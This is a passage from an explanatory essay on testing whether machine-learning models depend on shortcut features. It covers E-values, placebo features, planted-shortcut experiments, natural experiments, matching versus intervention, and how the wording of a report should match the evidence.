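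The E-value for an accuracy gap depends on whether it is calculated from correct answers or from errors. If a model has 89% accuracy with the shortcut and 77% without it, the ratio of correct answers is 1.16, which gives an E-value of 1.6. The ratio of errors is 23/11, or 2.09, which gives an E-value of 3.6. The same gap looks fragile by the first calculation and fairly robust by the second. A tester should report which ratio the E-value uses, or use *d* times *p*, which gives the same result either way.

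A large E-value does not rule out a strong confounder. In the earlier difficulty example, a model that ignored the shortcut produced exactly these accuracies because hard items had seven times as many errors as easy ones and were three times as common in the slice without the shortcut. VanderWeele and Ding also say that the E-value doesn't cover measurement error, biased selection of examples or selective reporting, and they propose no cut-off. A tester who tried fifty slices and reported only the largest gap would get an E-value that overstates the evidence.

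Researchers have rarely treated a low E-value as a warning. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 14 concluded that remaining confounding probably threatened any of their main results. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding was likely to affect the result and 1.82 where they thought it was unlikely, so the E-value evidently did not determine their judgment. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020), VanderWeele and Mathur accept that some papers misuse the measure, but reply that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

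VanderWeele and Ding suggest calculating how much leaving out each recorded property would change the result, and comparing a possible hidden property with that. If leaving out question length changes a gap by 2 points, a hidden property would have to matter six times as much to explain 12 points. But the recorded properties may matter less than a hidden one. In the politicians' portraits that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied, hair length was the important property, and the original comparison did not use it.

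### Placebo features

Besides calculating how strong a confounder would have to be, a tester can look for signs of one by measuring the gap for a placebo feature. Medical researchers call this a negative control. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes it as an exposure and an outcome with no known causal relation, so any association between them points to remaining bias.

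The best placebo shares the suspected confounder. Rosenbaum's 2006 paper gives an example. People in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease may notice pain less and so take fewer painkillers, which would make ibuprofen appear to protect against the disease. Acetaminophen also relieves pain but, unlike ibuprofen, is not an anti-inflammatory drug. In one study, people who took only anti-inflammatory painkillers had about half the Alzheimer's rate of people who took only other painkillers. Noticing less pain should reduce the use of both kinds, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

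For rackets, benches beside the court might serve as a placebo. Suppose that the detector ignores both people and benches, but performs 30 points better when the racket is in full view. If fully visible rackets are 40 percentage points more common in images with people than in images without them, but only 10 points more common with benches than without, the performance gap is 12 points for people and 3 for benches. Subtracting the bench gap from the people gap would leave 9 points of bias that look like an effect of people. The subtraction removes all the bias only if the placebo is linked to the hidden property as strongly as the suspected shortcut is, and the tester can't check that without knowing what the property is.

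The opposite mistake is also possible, because the model may use the placebo. If it uses benches to predict tennis, part of the gap for benches is a real effect, and subtracting the whole gap understates the effect of people. If both features help equally, the comparison shows no difference, even though the model uses both.

### Control models and a planted shortcut

Subtracting the gap measured on a control model trained without the shortcut can remove too much or too little, because hard examples may lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Also, with public models, the tester may not know whether the control's training data lacked the shortcut.

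Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, trained a series of models that differed in how common the shortcut was. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, Singh put a chosen share of the sentences into capitals if they were negative and lower case if they were positive. The gap is the accuracy on test sentences that all follow this rule minus the accuracy on unaltered ones:

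| Training sentences with the shortcut | Gap for Llama 3.2 1B | Gap for Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 points | 17.4 points |
| 95% | 17.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 99% | 51 points | 39 points |

Llama's accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% with no shortcut in training to 49.0%, about the level of guessing, with the shortcut at 99%. A second planted shortcut, a label such as "Speaker 1:" before each sentence, produced smaller gaps of 30 and 15 points at 99%.

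These results are good evidence that a gap can track a model's dependence on a shortcut, but only when someone has planted the shortcut. Singh chose which sentences to alter, so there was no reason to expect the altered test sentences to be easier or harder than the others apart from the shortcut. That makes the comparison close to an intervention. When a shortcut occurs naturally, the examples that contain it may differ in other ways, and these results don't show how accurately the gap would measure the model's dependence on it.

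Singh also studied a natural shortcut in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models can do well on it by checking how many words the two sentences share. When no training examples fitted this cue, Llama scored 17.1 points lower on examples where the cue was right than on a balanced set. When 99% fitted it, Llama scored 14.7 points higher. Singh attributes the lower score to the balanced set being easier. If so, the raw gap of 14.7 points understates how much the model depended on the cue at 99%.

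Another possible explanation is that the model trained with a 0% share learned to use the cue in reverse. Singh built these training sets by sampling a chosen share of examples that fitted the cue. If 0% means that none did, the cue pointed to the wrong answer throughout that model's training. The proper control would then be the model trained with a 50% share, for which the cue carried no information.

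The study covers only two small models. The gap also depended on more than how common the shortcut was. In a separate comparison using 10,000 training sentences, Llama's gap for capitals was 30.2 points at the same 99%. The paper reports similar patterns with other random seeds, but it labels those curves "illustrative", so they are weak evidence of how much the gap varies between runs.

### Natural changes

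Sometimes an outside event changes the shortcut for reasons unrelated to the test. Feder and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that detects a medical condition from doctors' notes. Some hospitals see the condition more often and format their notes differently, so the classifier learns to rely on the formatting and does worse at new hospitals. If one hospital changed its template overnight, a tester could compare the classifier's accuracy on notes from just before and just after the change.

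A new X-ray scanner offers a similar opportunity. In the hip-fracture study, the scanner was one of the properties linked to fractures, so a model might respond to marks that a particular machine leaves on its images. If the hospital replaces the machine and its patients stay similar, a sudden change in the model's errors would suggest that it used those marks. But the new scanner may also take sharper images, which would change the errors of a model that used only the bone. The hospital may also have changed its staff or referral rules at the same time.

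A training cut-off date separates questions that a model could have seen from questions published too late. The later questions may be harder, so the tester needs a second model with a different cut-off. Suppose that model A's training data ends in June and model B's in December. Accuracy on questions from the spring and the autumn might be:

| | Spring questions | Autumn questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
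| Model A (could not have seen the autumn questions) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Model B (could have seen both) | 82% | 78% | 4 points |

The 6-point difference might come from model B having seen the autumn questions. That explanation assumes that any extra difficulty would have lowered both scores equally, and that model B gained nothing else from the later data. The second assumption is doubtful for questions about recent events, because the model could have learned the facts without seeing the questions.

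Rosenbaum's 2002 paper shows how quickly the result of a natural experiment can become uncertain. It reanalyses data on 66 pairs of fast-food restaurants, each pair with one in New Jersey and one in Pennsylvania, from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Assuming no hidden bias, the estimate is a gain of about 2 employees per restaurant. With Γ at 1.5, the lowest possible estimate is a gain of 0.14, and with Γ at 2 it is a loss of 1.22.

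Repeating a comparison elsewhere adds less than it seems if the bias is the same. Rosenbaum observes that drivers who wear seat belts probably drive more cautiously in Montana, Rome and Tokyo. A second study of chest drains that fails to record the same illnesses mostly reduces chance error. A check that addresses a different weakness adds more, even if it has problems of its own.

### Is an adjusted comparison ever enough?

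Some researchers accept a causal conclusion from matched data as long as the assumptions are stated. Feder and colleagues' proof supports this position, since the conclusion follows from the proof's conditions. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) goes further and says that matching can "emulate perfect intervention" on a shortcut. Its method first trains an ordinary classifier that picks up a shortcut, such as colour. It then uses that classifier to select training examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, and trains a new model on them. This can work if the first classifier has learned the shortcut and little else. In natural photographs, balancing one feature may leave others that are still correlated with the answer.

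Other researchers require manipulation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) first screen a text classifier by checking whether it predicts the answer associated with a feature too often when the feature is present but that answer is wrong. They say that this "does not establish causality", because something else could be raising the rate. To count a feature as causally exploited, they rewrite examples to remove it while preserving the meaning, and require the average probability of the associated answer to fall by a statistically significant amount that exceeds a set minimum. Of ten features, they confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. Associations in the training data could not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

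But manipulating examples also requires assumptions. When an example contained several suspected features, Ravuru and Srivastava's system removed them together by default. It then counted a fall in probability as evidence for every feature whose removal it had verified, even if only one of them caused the fall. On a test of toxic comments, they also tried a stricter version that removed one feature and kept the rest.

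Both sides can agree on the conditions and still disagree about when it is reasonable to assume they hold. A tester who can make a clean edit in an afternoon has little reason to rely on an assumption about unrecorded properties. But when no edit is possible, rejecting every adjusted comparison would discard useful evidence. The case for accepting an adjusted comparison is strongest when people understand what affects the model's score and have recorded most of it, as with the restaurant reviews, and much weaker for photographs.

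### How to word the result

The wording of a report should match the evidence. These examples use an invented test of whether a model relies on hints in exam questions:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Performance differs: the model was right on 89% of questions with hints and 77% of those without." | Reliable labels, the size of each slice and a confidence interval for the gap |
| "The gap was 12 points after matching on topic and length." | The same, plus a balance check and a description of the questions that remained |
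| "A hidden property worth 30 points would have to be 40 percentage points more common among questions with hints to explain the gap." | A matched gap, plus a discussion of which properties might be that strong |
| "The results suggest that the model uses hints." | A matched gap that the likely confounders are too weak to explain, supported by a check with different weaknesses, such as a good control model |
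| "If we have recorded every important confounder, hints raise accuracy by about 12 points on questions like these." | Good reasons to believe all three conditions, stated in the report |
| "Adding a hint raised accuracy by 9 points on these questions." | The same questions with and without hints, a check that the edits changed nothing else, and a placebo edit |
| "The model depends on the shortcut." | An intervention on this model that changes its output by more than a placebo does, on inputs like those it meets in use |

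A model can depend on a shortcut even if its accuracy doesn't change when the shortcut is removed, because the shortcut can help on some inputs and hurt equally on others. A claim of dependence should also name the model that was tested with changed inputs. Weng and colleagues' edited X-rays justify saying that their own networks depended on chest drains. Nobody tested the 2019 copy of CheXNet this way, so the evidence supports saying only that it detected pneumothorax less well when there was no drain, and that reliance on drains is a likely reason.
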